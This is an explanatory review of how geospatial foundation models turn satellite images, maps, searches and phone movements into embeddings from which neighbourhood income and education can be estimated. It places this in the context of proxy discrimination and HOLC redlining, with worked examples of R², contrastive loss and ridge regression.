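# Predicting Income, Education and Other Sensitive Attributes from Images and Location Data, and the Risk of Proxy Discrimination

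## Sensitive attributes, proxies and redlining

Machine-learning models can estimate the income and education of a neighbourhood's residents from satellite images, street photographs, maps or movement records. These estimates are useful to planners and aid agencies, but they also raise an old problem in lending and insurance. A firm that never asks about a customer's income or race may still treat people differently because of it by relying on a correlated fact, the most familiar being an address.

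Suppose a company knows only a customer's address. Ordinary mapping software can convert it to a latitude and longitude, and a freely available model can convert those to 64 numbers. Gursoy (2026), in *CartoVec*, trained such a model for the north-eastern United States to predict the land use, roads, shops and other places that open map data record at and around some 30.7 million points. The training data did not include incomes or degrees. Gursoy then fitted a small second model to predict census figures from the 64 numbers, and tested it on areas left out of the fitting. It explained 43% of the variation in median household income between neighbourhoods (on a logarithmic scale) and 49% of the variation in the share of adults with a bachelor's degree. The same kind of model explained 6% and 9.5% when given only latitude and longitude.

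The company could follow the same steps. It would get an estimate for the customer's surroundings, which may be very wrong for the customer. Gursoy warns that accuracy on area figures does not make a model suitable for individual decisions in credit, insurance or policing. In the United States, the company could also look up the neighbourhood's median income, which the government publishes, but someone would have to decide to do that. Once the 64 numbers are in a customer database, any model fitted on them can pick up neighbourhood income without anyone looking for it, even though no column has that name.

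### Embeddings, attributes and proxies

Researchers call the list of 64 numbers an embedding, and the model that produces it an encoder. An embedding summarises something complicated, such as an image, a text or a place, in a form that other models can use. *Towards foundation models for insurance risk modelling* (Blier-Wong, 2026) explains that a single number in the list may have no identifiable meaning, and that later models use the numbers together. An encoder trained on broad data and reused for many tasks is called a foundation model. It is a geospatial foundation model if the data describe the Earth's surface or the people on it.

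The small second model in the example is a downstream model. It can be very simple, but it needs known values to learn from, such as incomes for some of the neighbourhoods. *General Geospatial Inference with a Population Dynamics Foundation Model* (Agarwal, Sun and colleagues, 2024) describes a Google model that makes embeddings of US postal codes and counties from maps, search trends, measures of how busy places are, weather and air quality. Linear regression, small neural networks and decision trees all did about equally well as downstream models using these embeddings.

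A sensitive attribute is a characteristic whose disclosure or use can harm people, such as income, education, race or health. A protected attribute is one on which the law forbids discrimination in a given setting. For example, US federal law protects marital status in credit but not in employment, where California protects it. Federal law protects race in housing, credit and employment. Income and education are usually not protected. The closest protected attribute is "source of income", which covers, for example, a tenant who pays with a government housing voucher. Saxena, Horn and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, list it as protected in housing in 15 states.

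A proxy is a variable, or a combination of variables, that carries information about an attribute and can stand in for it. Proxies are hard to deal with because they seldom carry only that information. A postal code may reveal something about race and also about burglary rates, which a mortgage lender has a legitimate reason to consider. A proxy also may not be visible in any single field. Blier-Wong points out that an embedding may reveal an attribute only when a model combines it with the insurer's other data. A check on the embedding alone would then miss the proxy. *Fairness Testing for Algorithmic Pricing* (2026) defines proxy discrimination as occurring when a pricing variable serves as a statistical substitute for a protected attribute, though other definitions are stricter or looser.

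### Why unprotected attributes matter

Income and education affect what people can get even when they have the money to pay. Saxena and colleagues cite research on families with housing vouchers who could afford homes in better-off areas but still ended up in poor, segregated ones because landlords rejected them for paying with vouchers. Living in such an area then worsens their schooling and access to work.

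In segregated cities, income is also tied to race in a complicated way. Ethnographic research from 2014, cited in the same paper, found that Black families earning at least $100,000 a year tended to live in neighbourhoods as disadvantaged as those of the average white family earning $30,000 or less. If that pattern holds, a model that infers income from neighbourhood will tend to underestimate the incomes of prosperous Black households. A firm using such a model to try to sort customers by income alone, which the law generally permits, would then treat Black customers worse than their incomes warrant.

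### Mortgage redlining and its maps

Redlining means refusing services, or offering worse ones, based on neighbourhood. The name comes from maps made by US federal housing agencies in the 1930s that marked the lowest-rated areas in red. The Home Owners' Loan Corporation (HOLC), founded in 1933, bought and refinanced over a million mortgages that borrowers could no longer pay. The Federal Housing Administration (FHA), founded in 1934, insured new loans by private lenders, which lowered their cost and lengthened their terms.

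From 1935 HOLC surveyed more than 200 cities and graded their neighbourhoods with the help of local real estate professionals. In Cleveland, 19 realtors helped prepare 189 area descriptions. *Associations between 1930s HOLC grades and estimated population burden of cardiovascular disease*, one of many recent health studies that use the maps, lists the grades as A (green, "best"), B (blue, "still desirable"), C (yellow, "definitely declining") and D (red, "hazardous"). The grades reflected the age of the housing and the residents' race, ethnicity and immigration status. The forms asked about "infiltration" by Black or foreign families. One neighbourhood in Camden, New Jersey, bordered a Black area but kept its A grade because high walls separated the two, according to the description quoted in NCRC's *Inequality map*.

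Historians agree that federal redlining happened but disagree about what the HOLC maps had to do with it. Markley (2024) calls the camps "HOLC Culpablism" and "HOLC Scepticism" in *Federal 'redlining' maps*.

The sceptics have the better evidence on the 1930s. *New Evidence on Redlining by Federal Housing Programs in the 1930s* (Fishback, Rose and colleagues, 2021) traced more than 16,000 loans in Baltimore, Peoria and Greensboro. HOLC had made 90% of its loans before the mapping began, and it lent to Black homeowners roughly in proportion to their numbers. The FHA largely shut out the poor urban neighbourhoods where most Black borrowers lived, and it did so in the same way before and after the HOLC maps were made. It used its own block-by-block data and manuals that advised against insuring loans in racially mixed areas.

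The evidence against the maps comes from what happened after they were drawn. The Chicago Fed's *New Data on Thousands of U.S. Neighborhoods Shows Direct Impact of Redlining* (2022) summarises a study of 149 cities. The study compared narrow strips on either side of the HOLC lines with strips along similar lines that no one had drawn on a map. Home ownership and house values fell behind on the lower-graded side over the following decades, and segregation rose. By a rough calculation, redlining accounted for 40 to 50% of the gap in house values from 1950 to 1980.

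This result depends on whether the undrawn lines make a fair comparison. They do if the realtors put the boundaries more or less in the wrong places, but not if they had correctly spotted the streets where two neighbourhoods were already drifting apart. *The HOLC Maps* (Fishback, LaVoice and colleagues, 2023) gives reasons to think they had. In the large cities it studied, house prices were already 9% lower on the D side of the C–D lines in 1930, at least five years before the first map, and values there fell further during the decade. The 149-city study addresses this objection by repeating its test on boundaries with little or no earlier difference, where it got the same result.

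Researchers also disagree about whether private lenders saw the HOLC maps. Amy Hillier, who searched the archives for them as a doctoral student, writes in Penn LDI's *One Agency's Maps Are Known for Documenting Redlining* that HOLC did not share them widely with private lenders and that they did not cause redlining. Reaves, Newton and colleagues (2026), in *How the Federal Home Loan Bank Board Shared Home Owners' Loan Corporation*, argue that private lenders did get them. The effect of the HOLC maps remains unsettled, but the FHA excluded Black neighbourhoods whatever that effect was.

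The 2023 study by Fishback and colleagues found that over 95% of Black homeowners in the cities it covered lived in D zones, but 92% of the homeowners in those zones were white. The D grade was therefore nearly useless for predicting an individual homeowner's race, since guessing "Black" would have been wrong at least nine times in ten. Yet refusing loans in D zones would have affected almost every Black homeowner in these cities. The study also estimates that racial bias in drawing the maps explains at most 4 to 20% of the concentration of Black households in D zones. Most of these households were deep inside areas with cheap, run-down housing, where decades of discrimination had left them few other choices. A grade can therefore describe lending risk fairly accurately and still pass on the effects of earlier discrimination.

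### Digital redlining

Around 2000, writers on internet commerce used "weblining" to mean charging customers different prices according to their profiles, and "digital redlining" to mean unequal access. "Weblining" has mostly dropped out of use. Chris Gilliard, a privacy scholar, popularised "digital redlining" and widened it to cover technology practices and investment decisions that enforce class boundaries or discriminate against particular groups. Because this definition includes class, it covers income and education whether or not the law protects them.

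The standard examples are still geographical. In one, an internet provider leaves poor districts with slow connections. According to a 2016 Bloomberg analysis cited by Saxena and colleagues, Amazon's same-day delivery disproportionately excluded minority neighbourhoods, and income differences alone could not explain the disparity. In 2019 the US housing department charged Facebook with letting advertisers draw a red line around an area to hide housing advertisements from the people in it.

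Poor areas may lack a service for several reasons, so a map of the gaps is not enough to establish redlining. When the economist James Prieger looked for redlining in US broadband in 2001, he found little evidence of it by income or by the Black or Hispanic share of the population, and mixed evidence for areas with more Native American or Asian residents.

### Where the income and education figures come from

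US studies of this kind mostly test their predictions against the American Community Survey, a sample survey that the Census Bureau runs continuously. For small areas, the Bureau pools five years of answers because one year's sample would be too small. Gursoy used the 2018–2022 figures for median household income and for the percentage of residents aged 25 or older with at least a bachelor's degree. These figures also have sampling error, so some of a model's apparent error comes from the survey.

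A census tract has between 1,200 and 8,000 people, ideally 4,000, according to the Census Bureau's *Geographic Terms and Concepts*. Each tract contains block groups of 600 to 3,000 people, ideally 1,500, according to *Census Block Groups Geographic Area Descriptions*. Block groups are made up of individual blocks, but the Bureau does not release survey results for blocks because, according to UCI Libraries, the numbers are too small to keep respondents anonymous. The block group is therefore the smallest area at which anyone can check an income model against published survey figures. Each block group still contains several hundred households, and the published median is a single figure for all of them.

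### What R² and r measure

Most of the results in this field come as a value of R², the share of the variation in the true values that a model's predictions explain. To calculate it, add up the squared errors of the predictions, divide by the squared distances of the true values from their own average, and subtract the result from 1:

R² = 1 − (sum of squared errors) ÷ (sum of squared distances from the average)

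Here are five invented places, with incomes in thousands of dollars. The average true income is 60.

| Place | True income | Predicted income | Squared error | Squared distance from the average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 54 | 196 | 400 |
| 2 | 50 | 48 | 4 | 100 |
| 3 | 60 | 70 | 100 | 0 |
| 4 | 70 | 62 | 64 | 100 |
| 5 | 80 | 66 | 196 | 400 |
| Total | | | 560 | 1,000 |

R² is 1 − 560/1,000, or 0.44. Perfect predictions would score 1, predicting 60 for every place would score 0, and anything worse would score below 0.

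The value 0.44 is realistic. *Earth Embeddings Reveal Diverse Urban Signals from Space* (Gong, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) reports it for block-group income (on a logarithmic scale) in six US metropolitan areas, predicted from embeddings of satellite data. In the invented example, the predictions are off by $9,600 on average, and the model ranks Place 3 as the richest of the five when it is actually in the middle. But the model still ranks the two poorest places below the other three. A model with this score is poor at estimating a neighbourhood's income but good enough to sort neighbourhoods roughly into poorer and richer, which may be all that a marketing department wants.

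The correlation r is a looser measure than R². It shows how closely the predictions rise and fall with the true values, on a scale from −1 to 1. For the five places r is 0.67, while R² for the same predictions is 0.44. Adding $20,000 to every prediction leaves r at 0.67, because the pattern of highs and lows has not changed, but lowers R² to −1.56, because R² also depends on how far the predictions are from the true values. A study that reports only r may therefore describe a model that ranks places tolerably but gets their incomes badly wrong. There can still be good reasons to use r. Agarwal and colleagues report R² for the country as a whole but switch to r inside single counties, where they consider R² not well defined.

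### Inference, action and harm

A high R² for income shows that someone could infer neighbourhood income from an embedding. It does not show that a company acts on that inference or that doing so harms anyone, and each of those claims needs its own evidence.

Comparing predictions with known values tests whether a model can infer a sensitive attribute. The test is better at showing that an attribute can be recovered than that it cannot, because a failure may only mean that the tester chose too weak a model. Finding out whether the attribute affects decisions requires examining the decisions themselves. Blier-Wong states that being able to predict an attribute from an insurer's data does not establish that the attribute changes anyone's premium or cover. A change in prices after the embedding is removed does not establish this either, because removing the embedding also removes much other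 information. Showing harm requires finding out who paid more or went without, and compared with whom. This depends on how the prediction is used, since the same estimate of poverty can lead a lender to avoid a district and an aid programme to choose it.

Researchers agree that the D grade on the HOLC maps tracked Black neighbourhoods, but they dispute whether lenders acted on the maps and whether the maps caused house values to fall. The D zones also show that a proxy can cause harm without reliably identifying anyone's race. A lender who refused every loan there would have shut out nearly all of a city's Black homeowners without being able to tell which residents were Black.

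## How images, maps and movement records become embeddings

An encoder starts as a neural network with random settings, and its embeddings are useless until it is trained. Training gradually adjusts the settings to lower the loss, which is an error score on a practice task. Developers choose a task that the network can do well only if the embedding holds a good description of the place, even though the task itself usually has no practical value. They also prefer tasks whose answers are already in the data. For example, a program can hide part of a satellite image and score the network on how closely it restores the missing part. This method, called self-supervised learning, lets developers train on millions of places because nobody has to label the images with incomes or anything else.

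*Geospatial Representation Learning* (Hao, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) separates location embeddings, which describe a single coordinate, from region embeddings, which describe an area such as a postal code. In the research it surveys, satellite images, lists of shops and other spatial data made up 67% of the data used in training, movement records 18% and social media 13%.

### Restoring hidden patches

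IBM, NASA and several universities trained the satellite model Prithvi-EO-2.0 by hiding parts of images. Szwarcman, Roy and colleagues (2024), in *Prithvi-EO-2.0*, used 4.2 million training examples. Each consists of four images of the same square of land, about 7.7 km across, taken one to six months apart. A pixel covers 30 by 30 metres and has six brightness values: blue, green, red and three kinds of infrared. Training then repeats four steps:

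1. The program cuts the images into small patches and hides a random subset.
2. The encoder turns each visible patch into a list of numbers, taking the other visible patches into account.
3. A second network, the decoder, receives these lists and a placeholder for each hidden patch, and fills in the hidden pixels.
4. The program computes the average squared difference between the filled-in pixels and the real ones, and adjusts both networks to reduce it.

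A network trained like this is a masked autoencoder, and people reuse its encoder. Clay, another open satellite model, also learns by reconstructing hidden patches.

Szwarcman and colleagues tested Prithvi on floods, crops and ecosystems, but they also trained it on cities. To vary the training set, they included 1,000 large image tiles that together cover about 60% of the world's urban area. To restore a hidden patch in a suburb, the network needs information about how far apart the houses are and how much greenery lies between them.

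Google's *S2Vec* (Choudhury, Suvarna and colleagues, 2025) applies the same method to a map. It divides the United States into cells of about 5 km² and counts what Google Maps lists in each one. Each cell has 116 counts, for features such as shops, restaurants, petrol stations, beauty services, roads and traffic lights. The cells form grids of 16 by 16, each covering about 1,300 km², often a large part of a metropolitan area. Each grid is structured like a digital photograph, but with 116 counts per cell instead of three colour values per pixel. The program hides half the cells, and the network predicts their counts from the rest.

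In an example from *Mapping the modern world* (Choudhury, 2026), a cluster of high-rise flats and an underground station suggest that a hidden cell nearby contains a grocery store. To make many such predictions, the network has to learn which things occur together in a city centre, a suburb or a rural area.

The trained S2Vec encoder produces an embedding of 256 numbers for each cell. In Choudhury and colleagues' algorithm, it computes them from that cell's own 116 counts. Neighbouring cells affected how the encoder learned to weigh the counts, but they are not used to compute a cell's embedding. Two cells with the same counts therefore get the same embedding, even if they are in different states. *LEON* (2026) describes a related masked autoencoder that uses hexagons instead of squares and data from OpenStreetMap, a map made by volunteers.

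### AlphaEarth's 64 numbers for every 10 metres

Google DeepMind's *AlphaEarth Foundations* (Brown, Kazmierski and colleagues, 2025) also learns by reconstruction, but it has to reconstruct more kinds of data than it receives. The model was trained on about 3 billion frames from 5.1 million sites, each 1.28 km across. The input for a site is roughly a year of optical, thermal and radar images from the Sentinel-1, Sentinel-2 and Landsat satellites, which the network processes like the frames of a video. Small decoders are trained to reproduce similar images from the resulting embeddings, as well as elevation, laser measurements of vegetation height, temperature, rainfall, stored water and, for the United States, a land-cover map.

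The loss is a weighted sum of four parts:

loss = a × reconstruction + b × uniformity + c × consistency + d × text

The reconstruction part measures the decoders' error. The uniformity part is high when embeddings of unrelated places point in similar directions, so lowering it spreads the embeddings out. Without this part, the embeddings could bunch together and stop distinguishing places. The consistency part compares an embedding computed from all the inputs with one computed after some are removed, because clouds and satellite failures often leave gaps. The text part rewards embeddings that match written descriptions of the same place from Wikipedia articles and records of plant and animal sightings. Brown and colleagues gave reconstruction a weight of 1 and uniformity a weight of 0.05.

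The output is 64 numbers for every 10-metre square of land for each year from 2017 to 2024, and anyone can download it. Google computed the released embeddings from Sentinel and Landsat images alone, as *Decomposing Earth Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) points out, so the climate data, land-cover map and articles influenced them only through training. The same paper describes Tessera, an alternative that produces 128 numbers for each pixel without using the neighbouring pixels.

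A 10-metre square is smaller than many house plots and far smaller than a census block group, but its embedding also reflects its surroundings because the network passes information between neighbouring parts of the image.

### Matching a coordinate with an image

Prithvi requires a satellite image of every place it embeds, whereas SatCLIP requires images only during training and can then turn any latitude and longitude into an embedding. *SatCLIP* (Klemmer, Rolf and colleagues, 2023) trains two encoders together, one for coordinates and one for satellite images, and each outputs 256 numbers. Training makes the two outputs similar when the image shows the place at those coordinates and dissimilar when it doesn't. This is called contrastive learning, and SatCLIP's approach is based on CLIP, an OpenAI model that matches images with captions.

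The program works on batches of around 8,000 coordinates and their images. Write s(i, j) for the similarity between the embeddings of coordinate i and image j, on a scale from −1 to 1. The loss for coordinate i is then:

loss(i) = −log [ exp(s(i, i) ÷ τ) ÷ Σⱼ exp(s(i, j) ÷ τ) ]

The numerator measures the match with the correct image. The denominator adds up the matches with every image in the batch, including the correct one. The fraction is therefore the correct image's share of the total, and the loss falls towards 0 as that share approaches 1. The constant τ, called the temperature, sets how much small differences in similarity matter.

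In an invented batch of three images with τ = 0.1, a coordinate might have similarities of 0.2 with its own image and 0.1 and 0 with the other two. Dividing by τ gives 2, 1 and 0, and the exponentials are 7.39, 2.72 and 1. The correct image's share of the total is 7.39 ÷ 11.11, or 67%, and the loss is 0.41. If training raises the first similarity to 0.4 and the others stay the same, the share rises to 94% and the loss falls to 0.07. SatCLIP also computes the loss in the other direction, matching each image against all the coordinates, and averages the two.

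Klemmer and colleagues used 100,000 images spread almost evenly over the world's land, about one per 1,500 km². The encoder interpolates between those points. Its designers can set how finely its output can vary from place to place, but with so few images, it describes regions better than streets.

GeoCLIP (Vivanco Cepeda, Nayak and Shah, 2023) uses photographs taken on the ground. It was built to work out where a photograph was taken by finding the coordinate whose embedding best matches the picture. The 4.72 million training photographs come from the sharing site Flickr and over-represent Western countries. The loss has the same form as SatCLIP's, but each batch also includes extra random coordinates as wrong answers, which are easy to produce because they need no photographs.

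An ordinary neural network given only a coordinate's two numbers tends to learn patterns that change slowly across the map. GeoCLIP therefore converts the coordinate into many sine and cosine waves, using long waves to distinguish continents and short ones to distinguish nearby places. A separate small network processes the waves at each scale, and the encoder adds their outputs to get 512 numbers. Vivanco Cepeda and colleagues found the location encoder useful for tasks other than working out where photographs were taken, and researchers now use it as a general source of embeddings. The newer *UniGeoCLIP* (2026) matches coordinates with street photographs, aerial images, surface heights and text all at once.

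### Predicting the map from a coordinate

CartoVec, the model in the customer address example, also takes only a coordinate, but Gursoy trained it without any images. The encoder turns latitude and longitude into a point on a sphere and expands that point into sine and cosine values at 20 scales. A neural network then reduces the resulting 123 numbers to 64. During training, a decoder predicts 2,137 facts about the map at and around the coordinate from those 64 numbers alone.

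| What the decoder predicts | Targets |
|---|---|
| Counts of shops, services and other places, by category | 1,880 |
| Land use, such as residential or commercial | 116 |
| Types of road, path, railway and water route nearby | 52 |
| Physical land features, such as beaches and cliffs | 44 |
| Water features | 32 |
| Land cover, such as forest or cropland | 7 |
| Network connection points nearby, and whether map labels are available | 6 |

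Counts of places make up 88% of the targets. The program counts each category within about 20 metres, 150 metres and 1 km of the point, so the encoder must hold information about both the building and the wider district. The full loss is:

loss = binary + count + 0.1 × jitter + 0.1 × variance + 0.05 × covariance + centre

The binary part measures errors on yes-or-no targets, such as whether the point lies in a residential area. The count part measures errors on the numbers of places, using a probability model that allows for most counts being zero. The two parts have equal weight, so the place counts dominate the loss less than their number would suggest. The jitter part moves each point by up to about a kilometre in each direction and penalises any resulting change in its embedding. The last three parts keep the 64 numbers from becoming constant, duplicating one another or drifting in a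 common direction.

After training, Gursoy discarded the decoder. The encoder's parameters now contain what it learned about local shops and land use, so users do not need the map.

### Combining searches, visits, maps and weather

Google's Population Dynamics Foundation Model (PDFM) also uses records of what people do. Agarwal and colleagues listed the 500 most frequent web searches in each US postal code in July 2022, leaving out those made fewer than 20 times, and kept the 1,000 searches that appeared on the most lists. They added counts of places in 1,192 Google Maps categories and a "busyness" measure that summarises a month of visits to each category. The remaining inputs are weather and air-quality readings.

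Agarwal and colleagues then built a graph that links two postal codes, or two counties, if their centres are within 100 miles of each other. The graph also links each postal code to any county it overlaps, and links places with similar searches. A graph neural network combines each place's data with data from the places linked to it, so a postal code's embedding partly reflects its neighbours and distant places where people search for similar things.

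The model outputs 330 numbers and is trained to reconstruct the original data from them. The first 128 are used to reconstruct the search data, the next 128 the map and busyness data, and the last 74 the weather and air quality data. The training loss grows with the square of small errors but only in proportion to large ones, so a few extreme values cannot dominate it.

This division let Agarwal and colleagues test each group of numbers separately. The search numbers alone predicted postal-code income almost as well as all 330 together, and so did the map and busyness numbers. The weather and air numbers did much worse, and within a single county they were almost useless for telling richer postal codes from poorer ones. The test does not fully isolate the sources, because the network mixes all of a place's data before it computes the 330 numbers, so some information from searches may have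 reached the weather group.

The original PDFM had one fixed embedding per place. *Earth AI* (Bell, Aides and colleagues, 2025) extended it to 17 countries and added monthly embeddings covering two years. The embeddings are designed to be comparable between countries, so that a downstream model fitted on US figures can also run on embeddings from Britain or Brazil.

### Predicting the next place in a movement record

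In *Pretrained Mobility Transformer*, Wu, He and colleagues (2024) describe a model that learns from the movements of individual phones. They used about 773,000 location histories from the Boston, Los Angeles and New York areas in January and February 2020. They divided each history into 2,832 half-hour steps and replaced the exact position at each step with the census block group that contained it. Each person's two months became a sequence of block groups, much as a text is a sequence of words.

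This model assigns a list of numbers to each block group and adjusts it during training, as language models do for words. Each list starts out random and isn't based on coordinates, a map or census data. The model combines it with the time of day and day of the week. In one training task, the model predicts the next block group from the earlier ones. In the other, half the positions are hidden and the model fills them in from the ones before and after. Block groups end up with similar lists if people use them in similar ways, for example by travelling to them from the same places at the same hours.

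The lists also contained information about education and income. Wu and colleagues fitted a small network to the lists from half of the block groups and tested it on the rest. The R² for the share of residents with a bachelor's degree was 0.48 in both Boston and New York. For median household income, it was 0.32 in Boston and 0.41 in New York. Because they split the block groups at random, many test areas bordered areas used for fitting, which probably made the task easier.

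They also found that two mostly Black block groups tended to have more similar lists than a mostly Black and a mostly white one. They suggest that residents spend time within their own racial communities more than living close together would explain. The comparison does not establish this, because it does not control for distance. Neighbouring block groups tend to have similar lists anyway, and in segregated cities mostly Black block groups are often neighbours.

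### Why the embeddings carry income and education

These training tasks involve things that vary with income and education, though none involves income or education itself. Richer households can afford bigger homes and larger plots, so their neighbourhoods are often less dense and have more trees. Shops and services depend on what people nearby can pay for. Searches and daily trips depend on people's jobs, interests and budgets. Klemmer and colleagues note that socioeconomic conditions are visible in satellite images through features such as building design.

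Suppose a city's rich suburbs have large gardens and its poor ones have closely packed houses. An encoder that restores hidden patches of satellite images must keep information about density and greenery to fill in the right pixels. A downstream model fitted to the embeddings and incomes of a few dozen neighbourhoods will then predict income elsewhere in the city from combinations of embedding values that rise with greenery and fall with density.

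AlphaEarth's uniformity term and CartoVec's variance and covariance terms probably help too. They penalize nearly identical embeddings for different places, which encourages the encoder to keep whatever distinguishes one place from another. In cities, much of that is related to wealth.

An embedding can reveal income only to the extent that the features it records correlate with income, and that correlation varies from place to place. Choudhury and colleagues point out that median income can differ greatly between postal codes in different states even when their buildings and satellite images look alike. Training can also remove information. CartoVec's jitter term favours similar embeddings for points up to roughly a kilometre apart, which makes it harder to capture a sharp change in income from one side of a road to the other.

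### Physical places and human behaviour

Some encoders learn only from the physical features of a place, while others also use records of what people do there. Bell and colleagues describe Google's AlphaEarth as representing structure and environment, and Google's PDFM as representing human activity.

| Encoder | What an embedding describes | Data on the physical place | Data on behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
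| Prithvi, Clay | Patch of a satellite image | Satellite images | None |
| AlphaEarth | 10-metre square | Satellite images, elevation, climate, land cover | None |
| SatCLIP | Coordinate | Satellite images | None |
| S2Vec | Cell of about 5 km² | Places and roads | None |
| CartoVec | Coordinate | Places, roads, land use and land cover | None |
| GeoCLIP | Coordinate | Photographs taken on the ground | Indirect, through what people photograph |
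| PDFM | Postal code or county | Places, weather, air quality | Searches and visits |
| Pretrained Mobility Transformer | Block group | None | Phone movements |

The boundary between data about places and data about human behaviour is not sharp. Agarwal and colleagues treat GeoCLIP's photographs as a sign of human behaviour, presumably because people choose where to go and what to photograph. A list of shops contains no customer records, but it still reflects customers' behaviour, because a wine merchant or a pawnbroker stays open only if enough people use it.

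The difference between satellite images and behavioural data matters most when a population changes faster than its buildings. If graduates move into an old industrial district, its roofs and streets may look the same from above for years. The shops will change sooner, and searches and daily trips may change within months. An encoder trained on satellite images could keep producing much the same embedding for the district, while the embedding from one trained on behaviour could reflect the new residents if its developers updated the data.

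Behavioural data also leave people out. Wu and colleagues warn that phone records can miss elderly people and the very poor, who may not have smartphones. Google's search data exclude postal codes with fewer than 1,000 people or an area under 3 km².

The Pretrained Mobility Transformer is the only one of these encoders that learns from individual people's movements over time. Reducing positions to block groups hides exact home and work addresses, but Wu and colleagues are concerned that someone who knew the personal details of a few users could still adapt the model to infer other people's gender, age, race and income from their long-term movements.

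## How embeddings become estimates of income and education

Turning an embedding into an income in dollars or a percentage of graduates requires a downstream model. This method is older than embeddings. Researchers used to choose the numbers that described a place themselves, and one well-known study used facts about the cars on local streets.

### Counting cars in Street View

In *Using Deep Learning and Google Street View to Estimate the Demographic Makeup*, Gebru, Krause and colleagues (2017) collected 50 million street photographs from 200 US cities. A program found 22 million cars in them, about 8% of all the cars in the country. A neural network then sorted each car into one of 2,657 categories, which were narrow enough to distinguish some model years of the same Honda.

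The researchers used each car's model to look up its make, body type, age, fuel economy and price. They then used these details to compute 88 figures for each area, such as the average price of its cars, the share that were hybrids and the share from each of 58 makes. The network picked the exact category only a third of the time, but it got the make right for 66% of cars, and when it got the body type wrong it usually chose a similar one. Averages over thousands of cars can be accurate despite many such errors.

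Gebru and colleagues predicted income with ridge regression, explained below, and education with logistic regression, set up so that the predicted shares of residents at five levels of schooling add up to 100%. They fitted both models to census figures from counties whose names begin with A, B or C, which contain 35 of the cities, and tested them on the 165 cities in counties from D to Z. This split is close to random because the first letter of a county's name has little to do with income. It also keeps each county whole, so a model could not score well by copying the income of the next postal code in the same county. Neighbouring counties could still end up on opposite sides of the split.

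Across the 165 test cities, the correlation r between predicted and actual values was 0.82 for median household income, 0.70 for the share of people with graduate degrees and 0.58 for the share with bachelor's degrees. R² cannot exceed the square of r, so it was at most 0.67, 0.49 and 0.34, respectively. These figures measure how well the model predicts differences between cities. For neighbourhoods within a city, Gebru and colleagues give examples, such as r = 0.87 for income across postal codes in Tampa.

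### Fitting a model to embeddings

With embeddings, nobody has to decide that cars matter or build a program to recognise them. The rest of the procedure is much the same:

1. Average the embeddings over each census area. A block group of one square kilometre contains 10,000 of AlphaEarth's squares.
2. Attach the published income or education figure for each area. Researchers often use the logarithm of income, because otherwise a few very rich areas would dominate the errors.
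3. Fit a downstream model to the areas with figures.
4. Apply the model to the embeddings of areas without figures.

Averaging loses information. If half of a block group is villas and the other half is tower blocks, its average embedding may resemble that of an area with medium-sized houses throughout.

Ridge regression is one of the simplest downstream models. It multiplies each number in the embedding by a weight and adds up the results:

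prediction = b + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + …

It chooses the weights that make the following sum as small as possible:

Σᵢ (yᵢ − predictionᵢ)² + λ Σⱼ wⱼ²

The first part adds up the squared errors over all the areas. The second part penalises large weights, and λ sets how strongly. With dozens or hundreds of numbers per area, a model without the penalty can fit accidents in the training data that do not recur elsewhere. If every variable is measured from its average, the best weights are:

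w = (XᵀX + λI)⁻¹Xᵀy

X is a table with a row for each area and a column for each number in the embedding, y is the list of incomes, and I is the identity matrix, which has ones on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere.

Here are four invented areas, each with an embedding of two numbers and an income in thousands of dollars. The average income is 60 and each embedding number averages 0 across the areas, so b is 60.

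| Area | x₁ | x₂ | Income | Ridge prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 88 | 80 |
| 2 | 1 | 0 | 72 | 70 |
| 3 | −1 | 0 | 52 | 50 |
| 4 | −1 | −1 | 28 | 40 |

The squares of x₁ add up to 4, the squares of x₂ to 2, and the products of x₁ and x₂ to 2. Multiplying x₁ by each area's distance from the average income and adding up gives 80, and doing the same with x₂ gives 60. With λ = 2, the formula becomes two equations:

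(4 + 2)w₁ + 2w₂ = 80

2w₁ + (2 + 2)w₂ = 60

Both weights are 10. For a fifth area with the embedding (0.5, 1) and no published income, the model predicts 60 + 5 + 10, or $75,000.

Without the penalty, the weights would be 10 and 20. The model would come within $2,000 of all four known incomes and would predict $85,000 for the fifth area. The ridge model's prediction for the poorest area is off by $12,000, but the model relies less on x₂, which is nonzero in only two areas. Which model predicts new areas better depends on the data, so researchers usually hold back part of the training data, try several values of λ and keep the one that best predicts the held-back areas.

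In a ridge model, raising x₁ by 1 always changes the prediction by the same amount. Boosted trees don't have this restriction. A decision tree sorts areas into groups with yes-or-no questions, such as whether x₁ is above 0.3, and predicts one value for each group. Boosting adds up many small trees, each fitted to the errors left by the earlier ones. The effect of one number can then depend on another. For example, greenery might go with wealth where homes are close together and with cheap land where they are far apart. This flexibility also makes it easier to fit chance patterns in the training data, and trees are poor at predicting incomes outside the range they were fitted on.

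### Three satellite embeddings compared

Gong and colleagues followed this procedure with three satellite embeddings for block groups in and around Atlanta, Chicago, Houston, Los Angeles, New York and Seattle. They tried linear regression and three methods based on trees, and a version of boosted trees called LightGBM did best on average. It gave these results for the logarithm of median household income:

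| Embedding | Numbers in the list | R² for income |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaEarth | 64 | 0.44 |
| Prithvi | 768 | 0.31 |
| Clay | 1,024 | 0.21 |

AlphaEarth did best with by far the shortest list. Compressing the other two lists to 64 numbers made their predictions worse, so their length does not explain their weaker results. Clay may have done worse partly because Gong and colleagues took one embedding for each image patch of 256 by 256 pixels, about 2.6 km across, so several block groups in a dense city could fall within a single patch.

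With a separate model for each metropolitan area, AlphaEarth's R² for income rose to 0.66 in Seattle, 0.63 in Atlanta and 0.60 in Los Angeles, but only to 0.47 in Chicago. A single model for all six areas probably does worse because similar streets go with different incomes in different cities. Income ranked in the middle of the 14 outcomes tested. The R² was 0.74 for the share of workers who drive to work alone and 0.16 for the share who cycle.

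The benchmark did not include education, which CartoVec and the Pretrained Mobility Transformer predicted somewhat better than income.

Gong and colleagues may have included the same places in both their training and test data. They pooled four years, 2020 to 2023, so most block groups appear four times. They randomly put 80% of the "spatial units" into training and 20% into testing, but they do not say whether the four records for each block group stayed together. If they did not, about 99% of the test records would have had a record of the same block group in the training data. The incomes in those records would also have been nearly identical, because census estimates for successive years share four of their five years of survey answers. The model's good score could then have come partly from matching test records to the same places in the training data.

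Gong and colleagues also trained models on each year separately, where each block group should appear only once. AlphaEarth's R² for income in those models was 0.41 to 0.42, so any inflation in the pooled figure of 0.44 is probably small. The comparison is rough because the single-year models were also trained on less data. The figures for individual cities also pool four years and could be more inflated.

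### Predicting smaller areas than the published figures cover

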